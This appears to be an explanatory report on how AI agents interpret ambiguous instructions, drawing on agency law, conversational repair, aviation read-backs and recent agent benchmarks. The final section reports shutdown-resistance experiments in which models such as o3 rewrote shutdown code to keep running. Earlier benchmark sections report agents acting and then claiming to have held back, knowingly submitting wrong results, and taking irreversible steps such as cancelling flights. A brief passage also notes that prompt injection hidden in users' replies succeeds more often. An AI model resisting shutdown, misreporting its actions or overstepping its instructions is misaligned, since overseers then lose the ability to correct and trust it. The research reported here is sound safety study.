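For "reduce exposure", selling some of the shares is a natural holding step. Suppose the manager wants to sell a million dollars of shares, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.4 that the manager meant today and 0.6 that the manager meant gradually over the week. Selling everything at once pushes the price down, which is a loss of 25 if the manager meant gradually, so the expected loss is 0.6 × 25 = 15. Spreading the sale over the week is a loss of 50 if the manager meant today, so the expected loss is 0.4 × 50 = 20.

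The agent could instead sell a fifth now and ask about the rest. If the cost of hurrying grows with the square of the amount sold, and the manager meant gradually, the first sale loses only 1, a twenty-fifth of the 25 lost by selling everything at once. If the manager meant today, an hour's delay in selling the rest might lose 4. Including 2 for the question, the expected loss is 4.2. The first sale also lets the agent see how far the price moves before it sells any more.

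Pausing purchases would be gentler but would offer little protection in a crash, because the fund would still hold the shares it already owns. A partial sale is less suitable if the manager may have meant a hedge, because the agent would then have to buy the shares back. The agent could take out a small, short-term hedge while it asks, if the manager has authorised it to trade hedging contracts.

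## Asking, reading back and announcing a plan

Merchants, brokers and banks acted on other people's unclear orders long before software did. When they chose the wrong reading, courts had to decide who should pay. The resulting law is the oldest settled body of rules on the subject. Judges have used it to decide when a human agent may act on a reading of an order and when the agent should have asked first.

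### Ambiguous orders in law

In *Ireland v. Livingston*, which the House of Lords decided in 1872, a sugar buyer in England was the principal, the legal term for the person who gives the orders, and merchants in Mauritius were the agents. The buyer ordered 500 tons at a price that had to cover freight and insurance, and allowed 50 tons more or less if that helped the merchants find a suitable ship. They sent 400 tons. The buyer rejected the sugar because the order was meant for a single cargo of about the stated size. The merchants thought it let them ship what they could get within the price.

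A lower court sided with the buyer, but the House of Lords reversed its decision. If an order can fairly be read in more than one way, and the agent acts in good faith on one reading, the principal can't disown the result by saying they meant another.

Courts had already applied similar reasoning to price and payment. In an 1851 case, the principal wanted goods sold to bring in 15 shillings a ton, "net cash". The agent sold them for sixpence more on two months' credit, and the court accepted this because the order could mean 15 shillings after allowing for interest. But in an 1830 case, an agent had undertaken to sell stock when the price was "at 85 or over", and the court held that the agent had to sell at 85 and could not wait for a higher price. Similarly, an AI trading agent told to reduce exposure "once the index is at 5,000 or above" should probably do so as soon as the index reaches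 5,000.

The protection covers an agent who misreads an instruction, but not one who disobeys it. An agent who was told to store goods in one warehouse but put some in another had to pay for the misplaced goods when they were destroyed, even though nobody had been careless.

In *European Asian Bank v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), a dispute over a letter of credit, the English Court of Appeal added a qualification. Robert Goff, who gave the judgment, said that someone who relies on their own reading must have acted reasonably in all the circumstances. If the ambiguity is obvious from the document itself and there is time, it may well be right to ask before acting, especially with modern communications. A bank in 1983 could ask by telex and avoid the weeks that the merchants in Mauritius would have waited for a reply by letter.

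Banks still work largely on the older rule. Under a statement of banking practice published by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a customer who applies for a letter of credit bears the risk of ambiguity in the instructions, and the issuing bank may fill in missing details unless the customer has told it not to. In a later case summarised by the ICC, the judge followed an English decision of 2000 and held that a bank that acts on a reasonable reading of ambiguous instructions is still entitled to its money.

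American law puts more weight on what the agent knows about the principal. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US law, an agent has authority to act if, when they act, they reasonably believe the principal wants them to. Another section, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, defines a reasonable interpretation. If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the phrase is read as a reasonable person in the agent's position would read it, given the context and the agent's duty of loyalty to the principal.

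The first step matters for an agent with a long message history. If the operator has always used "shut it down" to mean a stop that engineers can reverse, the agent can't justify deleting the servers on the grounds that other companies use the phrase differently.

The Supreme Court of Colorado (1935) quoted the first edition of the Restatement, under which an agent isn't liable for following a reasonable but mistaken interpretation. The judges in that case had to piece the orders together from letters the two sides had sent each other. An AI agent often has to piece together its instructions from a chat thread in the same way.

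These rules settle who bears a loss after it has happened. They apply to people and firms that can pay, whereas a comment in the third Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. They also protect any reading that was fairly open, even if another was more likely or would have done less harm if wrong. That protection doesn't help an operator whose payments service is down at noon. Goff's qualification is the useful part for an AI agent because it identifies when going ahead without asking is hard to excuse. An agent can send a question in seconds, so the uncertainty is usually whether anyone will answer in time.

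### Open questions and candidate readings

People interrupt each other to clear up problems remarkably often. Mark Dingemanse and colleagues (2015) compared recordings of informal conversation in 12 languages and found that it happened about once every 1.4 minutes. Linguists call this repair. In every language, listeners had the same basic choices:

- an open request, such as "What?", which indicates a problem without locating it;
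- a request for one part, such as "Shut it down when?";
- an offer of a candidate reading for the speaker to confirm, such as "You mean after tonight's batch?"

Listeners tended to ask the most specific type of clarifying question they could. This makes less work for the speaker, who can confirm a suggested interpretation with "yes" but has to restate the message after "What?"

When an AI agent asks an operator to clarify an instruction, it should normally offer possible meanings to choose from, because it has usually worked out the main ones before it decides to ask. If it asks "What do you mean?", the operator may well just repeat the instruction ("Shut it down!!"), which doesn't help an agent that has already read it. Speakers often respond to "What?" this way, since the listener may not have heard.

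Unlike an open question, a question that lists options can omit the right one. "Sell today or over the week?" leaves out hedging, so a hurried manager who wants to hedge may pick the closer of two wrong answers. A busy operator may also approve whatever the agent suggests first. The agent can reduce both risks by adding "or something else" and by listing first the reading that would do the least harm if accepted by mistake. An operator may also answer "yes" to an either/or question, which doesn't choose between the readings, so the agent has to ask again.

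### Building one useful question

"Shut it down" leaves several things unclear, including when to start, what method to use and what the end state should be. An operator who gets nine questions at once may not answer them, so the agent needs to find the one gap where an answer would help most. It can do this by estimating the value of information for each gap.

In the payments case from the previous section, the agent's best option without an answer about timing was to refuse new payments all day, at an expected loss of 8.6. Suppose there is also a 0.1 chance that the operator wants the servers removed for good. Without an answer, the agent would keep them, and at the earlier fee of 1 a day its expected loss for the day would be 0.1 × 1, or 0.1. A question about timing is therefore worth 86 times as much as a question about deletion. Although a wrong deletion is the worst mistake the agent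 could make, asking wouldn't prevent one, because the agent would keep the servers anyway.

If a gap has an easy and safe default like this one, the agent can use it, mention it briefly, and save its questions for gaps without one.

| Instruction | Question | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Shut it down" | "Are you sure?" | "Yes", which fits every reading |
| "Shut it down" | "Should I do it gracefully?" | "Yes", with no start time and no limit on how long it takes |
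| "Shut it down" | "Stop payments now, or at 22:00 after the evening run? Either way I'll leave the service ready to restart." | A start time, and a chance to correct the end state |
| "Reduce exposure" | "By how much, by when, in which holdings, and should I sell or hedge?" | An answer to one part, or none until later |
| "Reduce exposure" | "Should I use the usual broker?" | A clear answer that hardly affects the outcome |
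| "Reduce exposure" | "Sell about $1 million of shares by today's close, or spread it over the week? Today will probably cost about $25,000 more. If you'd rather hedge, tell me." | A pace, and a chance to correct the amount or the method |

The better trading question includes the estimated cost because the manager may not know that selling quickly is expensive. The manager might want the shares sold today if doing so costs $25,000 but not if it costs $250,000. The figure also lets a manager who has been watching the market say that the estimate is wrong.

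The question should name specific times and amounts. If the agent asks "Now or later?", the operator may answer "later", and the agent then has to ask how much later. "Tonight" can mean different hours to an operator in London and a server in Virginia, so the agent should give a clock time and, if it could be unclear, the time zone. The agent should also say what it is doing in the meantime, for example "I've stopped new payments while I wait", because an operator who thinks nothing has happened may send someone else to shut it down.

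Asking also creates a security risk. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that hostile instructions succeeded far more often when hidden in the reply to an agent's question than when hidden in ordinary tool data. For OpenAI's o3, the success rate was 34.0 per cent in replies and 1.8 per cent in tool data.

### Reading back an instruction

A clarifying question helps only if the agent has noticed that the instruction is unclear. A read-back can catch a misunderstanding that neither side suspects, because the receiver states what they are about to do and the sender listens for mistakes.

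In US aviation, the FAA's *Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities* requires pilots to read back any instruction to stop short of a runway. Controllers must make sure that pilots acknowledge instructions and that read-backs of altitudes, headings and other items are correct. If a read-back is wrong, garbled or incomplete, the controller corrects it.

The second check fails more often than the first. In the 1990s, Kim Cardosi and colleagues, working for the US Department of Transportation, analysed recordings of controllers and pilots. Fewer than 1 per cent of read-backs contained an error, but controllers failed to correct a sizeable minority of those errors. If the error rate were 1 per cent and controllers missed a third, about one read-back in 300 would leave a pilot acting on the wrong instruction. A controller who has just said "six thousand" expects to hear it back, and may already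 be thinking about the next aircraft.

Nuclear plants use a stricter form, known as three-way communication. A supervisor gives an instruction, a member of the control-room staff repeats it, and the supervisor confirms that the repetition is right before anyone touches the equipment. In aviation, a controller who hears a correct read-back often says nothing more, so the pilot can't tell whether the controller agreed or wasn't listening. The supervisor's confirmation removes that doubt but adds a few seconds.

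Control-room staff generally repeat equipment names and numbers exactly but can put the rest of the message into their own words. An AI agent has reason to do the same. It should put an instruction like "Shut it down" into its own words but repeat "Payments-EU-2" letter for letter, because a slightly different name could belong to another server.

Repeating an ambiguous phrase can't reveal that the agent and the operator read it differently. Suppose an agent's reading of "shut it down" is wrong one time in five. If it replies "Understood, shutting it down", every operator will agree, including those who meant something else, and the agent will still be wrong 20 times in 100. The exchange may even do harm, since both sides now believe they have checked. If the agent writes "Refusing new payments now, letting current ones finish, servers off by 14:20 and ready to restart", an operator who wanted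 the shutdown tonight can spot the mistake. If operators catch three-quarters of such mistakes, the agent will be wrong 5 times in 100.

A read-back could not have helped Flight 514, because its approach clearance gave no altitude. According to the FAA, controllers must now either wait until an aircraft is on a published part of the route before clearing it for an approach, or assign an altitude for it to hold until it gets there. If they assign an altitude, the pilot can read it back and the controller can check it.

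An agent's read-back should therefore state what it has inferred, especially the time and the method. It should leave out anything nobody could get wrong, since people tend to skim long messages. For "reduce exposure", it might write "Selling $1 million of shares in equal amounts each day until Friday, no hedges". If the agent is working from a list, it should also say what the items are. Atlassian's engineers had a list of identifiers that looked correct to everyone who reviewed it, but the reviewers would probably not have approved a read-back of "permanently delete 883 customer sites".

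The agent should wait for the third message before taking an irreversible action. If it can easily undo the action, it can start straight away and let the operator correct it.

### Announcing a plan

Often nobody is there to reply. The agent can then announce a plan, such as "I will stop new requests now and shut down at 22:00 unless you object." If the operator doesn't reply, the agent goes ahead with the plan, whereas an unanswered question would leave it without a decision.

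Courts have also long had to decide whether silence amounts to agreement. The High Court of Australia's *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906) concerned a New York paper manufacturer with agents in Sydney. The agents' written terms required them to submit all contracts to New York "for approval". In December 1903 they agreed in the manufacturer's name to supply paper to a firm, Spicer, and the manufacturer failed to perform. The manufacturer argued that it had never approved the contract, that Spicer had to prove a positive approval, and that it could assume its agents were keeping to their terms.

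Chief Justice Griffith thought the clause could mean either that the agents could only pass on offers or that they could make provisional contracts that stood unless New York rejected them. Citing *Ireland v. Livingston*, Griffith held that Spicer was entitled to the benefit of any reasonable reading. If the manufacturer knew of the contract and didn't reject it within a reasonable time, a jury could infer that it had agreed.

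The court only sent the case back for a new trial, at which a jury could infer consent from the manufacturer's silence or decline to, so the decision does not establish that silence means consent. Spicer also had other evidence. The manufacturer had supplied newspapers in Brisbane and Melbourne under similar contracts that the same agents had made in its name, and letting those contracts stand made its silence stronger evidence of consent. The agents had also told Spicer that some of the paper was on its way.

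Before it relies on silence, an AI agent should likewise check that the operator saw the plan, had enough time to object, and knew the agent would go ahead without an answer. The easiest way to ensure the last of these is to agree in advance on a standing rule, such as "for restartable services, go ahead if I haven't replied in an hour". An operator who has never agreed to such a rule may read "unless you object" as a courtesy and assume that nothing will happen until they reply.

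Sending a plan doesn't show that anyone has seen it. At JPMorgan, Ina Drew received the traders' four scenarios as an attachment and later said she hadn't focused on them. The sender's belief that the message got through isn't enough either. In 1994, a Northwest Airlines captain leaving Los Angeles mistook another flight's climb instruction for his own and read it back, but the other crew's simultaneous reply drowned him out. He took the controller's silence as confirmation and climbed towards the other flight's altitude. In 1999, a federal appeals court overturned a ruling that had excused him.

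The evidence that silence provides can be calculated. Suppose an agent is 70 per cent sure that its plan is what the operator wants, and an operator who reads a wrong plan always objects, while one who reads a right plan says nothing. If *s* is the chance that the operator has read the message, then:

P(plan is right | silence) = 0.7 ÷ [0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − *s*)]

If *s* is 0.9, silence raises the agent's confidence to 96 per cent. If *s* is 0.5, confidence rises only to 82 per cent, and if the operator is asleep, it stays at 70. An agent that announces a plan at three in the morning with a ten-minute deadline is almost certain to get no reply, but that silence is no evidence that the plan is what the operator wants. The deadline should be late enough that the operator is likely to have seen the plan.

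Even 96 per cent isn't enough for some actions. Suppose the agent plans to delete the servers, and a mistaken deletion would lose 200. With a 4 per cent chance of a mistake, acting on silence has an expected loss of about 8, against 1 for keeping the servers another day. Silence shouldn't count as consent to anything irreversible unless waiting is also very harmful. It also doesn't extend the agent's permissions. An agent that isn't allowed to trade hedging contracts still can't buy one after announcing that it will.

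### If nobody answers

The announced plan for the payments service has two stages. The agent can stop new requests at once, since that is only a holding step, but it should check the plan again before the shutdown at 22:00. If the evening run is late and payments are still clearing, the plan's assumption no longer holds, and the agent should postpone the shutdown and announce the new time. If nothing has changed, it can stop the service and leave it ready to restart, provided the operator has agreed that it may proceed without a reply. Without that agreement, it should keep refusing new requests and try to reach someone else with authority over the service.

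When the instruction is "reduce exposure", each sale is hard to reverse, so the agent can divide the plan into stages. It might announce "I will sell $200,000 of shares at 15:00 today and the same each day until Friday, unless you object." A manager who misses the first message can still stop the other four-fifths of the sale, and the agent can report the price it got before the next stage. If nobody has replied by the third day, probably nobody is reading the messages. The agent should then reach the manager another way, by telephone if necessary, instead of treating the silence as approval.

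Objections will often be as short as the original instruction. If the operator writes "hang on", the agent should pause the next stage even if it's unclear whether the operator dislikes the timing, the method or the whole idea, because a needless pause usually does little damage. The agent can then ask which part to change, and should mention any harm the pause is causing, such as faulty payments that are still going through.

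In an emergency, the agent may have to act first and announce afterwards. Under the FAA's manual, pilots may depart from a clearance as necessary to deal with an emergency, but they must tell the controller as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance. An agent that cuts off an intruder without waiting for an answer should likewise report at once and ask what to do next, because the emergency may not justify further steps.

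### What to record

The agent should write down its reading before it acts. An entry made beforehand is better evidence than an explanation like the one the PocketOS agent gave afterwards, because it at least shows what the agent told people at the time. The entry should include:

- the operator's exact words and when the agent received them;
- the reading it chose, and any others it took seriously;
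- the question, read-back or plan it sent, with the time and the channel;
- the reply, or the absence of one;
- what it did, when, and how to reverse it.

If nobody replied, the agent should record "no objection by 22:00", not "approved". Someone who reads "approved" a month later will assume that a person made a decision. The agent may also search its own records the next time this operator writes "shut it down". A reply of "yes, 22:00 is right" shows what the operator meant, but an operator who didn't reply may just have been at dinner. If the agent recorded that silence as approval, it will mistake its own guess for the operator's usual practice.

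## How current AI agents handle unclear instructions

Most of the agents researchers tested in 2025 and 2026 often failed to notice when an instruction left out something important. To test this, researchers usually take a task the agent can do, remove some details from the instructions, and give the agent a tool for asking about them. Another language model plays the user and has the full instructions.

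An agent that fails such a test may have missed the gap in the instructions, asked a question that brought no useful reply, or received the right answer but made little use of it. Models differ in where they fail.

### Noticing the gap

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 reports of software problems that human reviewers had judged complete enough to work from. A model then shortened each report, removing many of the code samples and error messages. In one experiment, agents received either the full or the shortened version and could choose whether to ask questions. An ideal agent would ask about every shortened report and none of the full ones.

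The researchers also varied how strongly the prompt encouraged the agent to ask questions. The neutral prompt let the agent ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest told it that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Gaps missed, neutral prompt | Gaps missed, strong prompt | Needless questions, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 36% |
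| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Llama missed few gaps under the strong prompt, but only because it asked about nearly everything. Qwen never asked, and Deepseek asked less when the prompt encouraged questions more strongly. Adding "ask if you're unsure" to an agent's instructions can therefore help, do nothing or backfire, depending on the model.

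That experiment counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, but some gaps appear later. For *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) had specialists rewrite 300 software and database tasks so that each contained three to five gaps. A gap could be a missing value, an ambiguous request or a contradiction, and an agent had to resolve every gap in a task to succeed. When given all the answers in advance, the four models solved 86 to 91 per cent of the database tasks and 64 to 88 per cent of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for the answers, the best scores were 38 per cent on database tasks and 12 per cent on software tasks.

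Missed gaps were a large part of the problem. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 62 per cent of the gaps and GPT-5.3-Codex resolved 15 per cent. On software tasks, no model resolved more than 38 per cent. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about general engineering practice that they fill software gaps with a common pattern, even when it is wrong for the task.

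They also gave Claude the written database tasks without access to the databases or the background documents. It found 11 per cent of the gaps, compared with 63 per cent when it could inspect them. An agent that asks all its questions before starting work will therefore miss many gaps. For example, it may learn that salaries go out in ten minutes only after it opens the payment schedule.

Agents can do worse when a detail is vague than when it is missing. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made incomplete versions of long tasks from three existing benchmarks and ran agents on them to see which missing details mattered. On one set of office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 30 per cent of the time when the researchers deleted a detail, but 19 per cent when they replaced it with a vague phrase, such as "a specific shade of blue" for an exact colour. They suggest that vague phrases lead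 agents to make confident guesses, whereas deletions are easier to notice. Success rates alone can't show what the agent noticed, but if the researchers are right, "shut it down at a suitable time" may be a riskier instruction than "shut it down".

### Asking a useful question

An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so Elfeki and colleagues penalise needless questions. They measure precision, the share of an agent's questions that address a real gap, and recall, the share of the gaps that it resolves. They combine the two as follows:

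Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five gaps and resolves four of them. Its recall is 80 per cent but its precision is only 8 per cent, so it scores 14.5 per cent, whereas the ordinary average of the two is 44 per cent.

On software tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked mostly good questions but too few of them, with a precision of 69 per cent and a recall of 26 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about three times as many questions, with a precision of 28 per cent and a recall of 36 per cent. It did better on database tasks, scoring about 62 per cent on both measures.

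The formula weights precision and recall equally, which is convenient for comparing models but not for deciding whether to interrupt someone. In the earlier payments example, a question carried a penalty of 2 and a mistaken deletion a loss of 200. The simulated human is also stricter than most operators would be. It answers an overly broad question with only "irrelevant question", where a colleague might have worked out what the agent needed.

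LHAW tested five models on 285 tasks with incomplete instructions, with and without a simulated user to ask. On the 100 tasks that used a range of software tools, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97 per cent of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 73 per cent. Being able to ask raised GPT-5.2's success rate by 32 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 31, but GPT-5.2 gained less than half as much per question. A model that judged the questions found fault with their quality in 97 per cent of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included questions. Across the models, the most common fault was packing several questions into one.

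Pu and colleagues then told Claude Sonnet 4.5 how available its user was. In one version, the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer. In another, the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only if guessing would lead to a factual failure.

| Stated situation | Questions in 300 attempts | Average progress on the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No user to ask | 0 | 39.3% |
| User waiting to answer | 266 | 64.9% |
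| User available but working on other tasks | 241 | 63.1% |
| Busy executive | 124 | 56.0% |

The model asked the busy executive fewer than half as many questions as it asked the waiting user but kept about two-thirds of the benefit, so the questions it dropped were mostly the less useful ones. How often it asked also depended on the task. It asked about once per attempt when the user was waiting and agents consistently failed without the missing detail, compared with about once in five attempts when the user was busy and agents could infer the detail.

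This is close to following the expected-loss rule, although the model wasn't calculating from stated losses. The lower progress also matters, because an operator who writes "don't disturb me unless it's essential" will probably get more wrong guesses as well as fewer messages. The operator may regret that instruction if one of the wrong guesses is about how fast to sell shares.

Agents can ask fewer questions if they look for answers first. In Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per task and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, yet they gained nearly the same amount of information, measured by how much the answers changed the meaning of the task description. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and then asked about what they couldn't learn from it. Deepseek often asked about technical details that the user didn't know. For the payments service, an agent can look up when traffic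 is lowest, but only the operator knows whether the company can wait until then.

### Using the answer

Getting answers to their questions didn't bring models back to the level they reached with complete instructions. In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required every model to ask questions, so the results didn't depend on whether a model noticed that information was missing. All six did better than they had with a shortened report and no questions. The best, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, reached about 80 per cent of the success rate they had with the full report. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 reached 61 per cent of its full-report rate, so better programming skill didn't bring a matching ability to use answers.

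An agent can obtain the information it needs and then fail to use it. Records of Qwen 3 Coder's work show that it received the locations of the files it needed to change, then used up turns searching the code for them anyway. It solved 40 per cent of the problems when it had obtained the file names and 48 per cent when it hadn't, though it may have asked for them on harder problems, which would explain the difference. A payments agent would make the same mistake if it learned that the operator wants a stop at 22:00 and then worked out its own time from the traffic figures.

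In LHAW, letting Claude Opus 4.5 ask questions raised its success rate from 47 to 78 per cent on the tool-use tasks, all of which it could solve with full instructions. GPT-5.2 rose from 69 to 91 per cent on software repairs, recovering everything it had lost to unclear instructions. Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing on those repairs, but its problem was that it rarely asked, doing so in only 11 per cent of its attempts. The judging model marked GPT-5.2 as misinterpreting the reply in 30 per cent of the attempts in which it asked a question, compared with 8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

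Some agents notice that they lack information and go ahead anyway. Elfeki and colleagues examined the database failures in which Claude Opus 4.6 had pursued the wrong objective or invented information. In 8 of 20 such cases, the model had clear evidence that its result was wrong but still submitted it, even though it could have asked a human.

### Acting when it should have stopped

A model that often asks or refuses may be cautious about everything, so *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests judgement with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, which makes it right to act in the first and to refuse or ask in the second. An agent scores only if it gets both right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25 per cent.

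Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4. On average, the models passed 81 per cent of the tasks that called for action and 59 per cent of those that called for restraint. Only Opus 4.7 did better on the restraint tasks than on the action tasks.

One of the eight categories is close to the case where an instruction doesn't specify the manner. Its standard example is "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving messages, deleting them or unsubscribing from mailing lists. On average, the models got 39 per cent of the pairs in this category right. GLM-5 had the best score, 53 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33 per cent. Each category contains between 30 and 39 pairs, so one pair changes a score by about three percentage points, and small differences between models mean little.

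An agent should need more confidence to change something than to write a report, but the models showed no sign of this. A judging model classed their final messages as refusals in 63 per cent of tasks that would change something and 62 per cent of tasks that only asked for information. Not every change is hard to undo, but a sensible agent's refusal rates would still have differed more.

When the models should have held back, they did so and said so 60 per cent of the time. In another 18 per cent of cases they took no harmful action but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong. In 20 per cent they went ahead, and in 3 per cent they acted and then claimed to have held back. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. They could have avoided this by checking that they could rebook before cancelling. Likewise,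 an agent told to restart a service should confirm that it can start the service again before stopping it.

In 74 per cent of the failures on tasks where the warning appeared during the work, the agent had already received the warning in a tool's output but carried on. More information would not have prevented these failures.

The scoring fails agents that take an easily reversed temporary step before asking. In the Gmail example, an agent that archived the messages and then asked whether to delete them would fail, as would one that deleted everything. Waiting also does no damage in the test, because nothing else changes while the agent works. Waiting does do damage when a payments service keeps charging customers twice, and an agent trained to do well on this test alone might stop and ask when it should first refuse new payments.

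### Missing time and manner in the tests

None of these four tests has a separate result for missing time. LHAW's list of details that researchers can remove includes "temporal" (deadlines and periods) and "method", but it groups both with numerical limits and other rules under "constraint" and gives results only for the whole group. Removing a constraint was especially harmful on the tool-use tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37 per cent of those versions, compared with 47 per cent overall, and being able to ask helped more than usual. The pattern reversed on the office tasks, with 50 per cent solved when a constraint was removed and 32 per cent overall, and asking about constraints brought no gain.

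Many of the time-related gaps also concern which data to use. LHAW's examples include "last 12 months", and HiL-Bench includes the question of how short a "quick" pit stop in a motor race has to be. An agent that asks about these can spot an undefined period, but may still not ask when to start selling shares. The tests cover end state mainly as the form of a finished file. They are therefore indirect evidence of how agents fill in timing and manner.

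Missing times are probably harder for an agent to notice than missing names. An agent that doesn't know which file to change will eventually get stuck, but one that doesn't know when to stop a service can stop it immediately. The command will work, and its output won't show that the operator meant tonight.

The scores may also make agents look worse than they are with ordinary instructions. Elfeki and colleagues excluded gaps that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as retrying a failed connection three times, but ordinary instructions like "Shut it down" often have such a default. The shortened requests in Ambig-SWE also tend to give fewer clues, such as error messages and code samples, than problem reports that people left incomplete themselves. Companies have since released newer versions of most of the models, so the scores are better evidence of the kinds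 of mistakes agents make than of how often current agents make them.

### Working to a clock

An agent that knows its deadline still has to act on it as time passes. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of AI agents negotiate a job offer, including salary and holiday, within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words a minute. The agents knew this but had no clock.

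Two agents using GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4 per cent of 300 negotiations when they were told the time limit once, at the start. They reached a deal in 32 per cent when every message also showed the seconds remaining, and in 98 to 100 per cent when the limit was on the number of messages instead of time.

The 240-second limit and the six-message limit were similar in size. The average message in the first condition had 93 words, which takes 37 seconds to say, so 240 seconds left room for at most six messages of that length. With a limit of six messages, 98 per cent of the negotiations succeeded. The agents apparently didn't convert the time limit into a number of messages, or did but didn't act on it. Their offers were worth almost the same with and without the countdown, but they accepted offers much less often when they couldn't see the time running out.

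For this model, repeated reminders to act urgently, without numbers, worked better than the countdown. So part of the difficulty was using the deadline to decide what to do, as well as knowing how much time was left. In later runs, the researchers told agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time themselves before each move.

| Model | Limit stated once | Told to estimate the time | Time left shown each turn |
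|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 14% | 35% |

Estimating the time helped two models and made no difference to the third. But in runs without the simulated speaking delay, GPT-5-mini did much worse when it had to estimate the time. With 240 seconds, its success rate fell from 98 to 21 per cent, and the researchers don't know why.

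Long reasoning can also make an agent act too late. Qwen3-8B reached a deal in 31 per cent of negotiations with its reasoning mode off. With it on, the model reached none, because it generated about 2,500 tokens (pieces of text) of reasoning for each message and ran out of time after a few turns. An agent that reasons at length about what "shut it down" means could use up the time when stopping would help most.

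These results come mostly from one negotiation. Showing the time made no difference to Qwen3-8B without reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning never reached a deal in either condition, perhaps only because it negotiated badly. No humans were tested for comparison, and people might also do poorly if they heard a time limit once and had no watch.

Sehgal and colleagues describe two earlier studies, both from 2025, with similar findings. In one, models shortened their answers when a user openly said they were in a hurry, though the effect varied with the model and the task's difficulty. In the other, agents failed to recognise when information they had looked up earlier was out of date. For example, an agent that found no salary payments waiting at noon might still rely on that result at ten at night.

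Most working agents can check a clock, but they have to do so at the right moment. The experiments suggest that the software around an agent should show it the current time and the time left at each step. For a shutdown at 22:00, the agent can also set a timer to wake it instead of having to remember.

### How models represent short and long periods

A model that uses time poorly may still have an internal record of it. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) examined seven small open models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. They wrote sentences about an awaited event and varied only when it would happen, from "tomorrow" to five hundred years away. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activity, to tell short periods from long ones. They used the probe to place each period on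 a scale.

A period's position on the scale rose roughly in line with the logarithm of its length:

position ≈ *a* + *b* × log(days)

Here *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each layer of each model. On this scale, the step from one day to ten days is as large as the step from ten years to a hundred. In every model, the formula accounted for over 90 per cent of the variation on average. People judge many quantities similarly, noticing proportions more than absolute differences.

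In another test, the models labelled a situation as short or long. Llama-3.1-8B was right 95 per cent of the time when the sentence contained a phrase such as "this afternoon" or "in five years", and 87 per cent when it had to infer the period from an activity such as paying seasonal bills or planning an estate. Six of the seven models did worse when they had to infer the period. Gemma2-2B fell from 87 to 70 per cent, on a test where guessing would score 50.

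A small model often has some information about whether an instruction concerns the near or distant future, even if nobody states it. It is less clear whether the model uses this information. Gupta and Shenk found that the parts of the network that represented the time period most strongly were almost entirely different from the parts that controlled its effect on the output. They didn't test whether a model would carry out an instruction at the right time.

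The time periods are also too coarse for most of the decisions this report covers. The shortest period in the graded sentences is one day, and the labelling test classes "right now", "before tonight" and "this week" all as short. A model could get every label right and still stop the payments service at noon when the operator meant ten at night.

### When the agent is the thing to be shut down

Some instructions concern shutting down the agent itself. Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, gave models simple maths problems and told them to allow themselves to be shut down if a message announced it. Partway through, they received a message saying that asking for the next problem would trigger the shutdown. In results from May 2025, OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, for example by rewriting the program that would have carried it out.

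The models were told to work through the problems and to allow the shutdown, but they weren't told which came first. A model could have taken this to mean that it should allow the shutdown once the work was done. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated whether this explained the behaviour. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's set-up and found that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task.

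They then changed the prompt to state that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, including the remaining problems. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting. In another version, they removed the conflict by asking the models to shut themselves down in the middle of a task, and all three always complied.

Palisade's Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish responded with *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), a much larger set of tests covering 13 models and more than 100,000 attempts. They agreed that wording mattered, since models resisted less when the instruction to allow shutdown was stronger and clearer. But some models still interfered when the prompt explicitly told them not to, and in one case this happened in 97 per cent of attempts.

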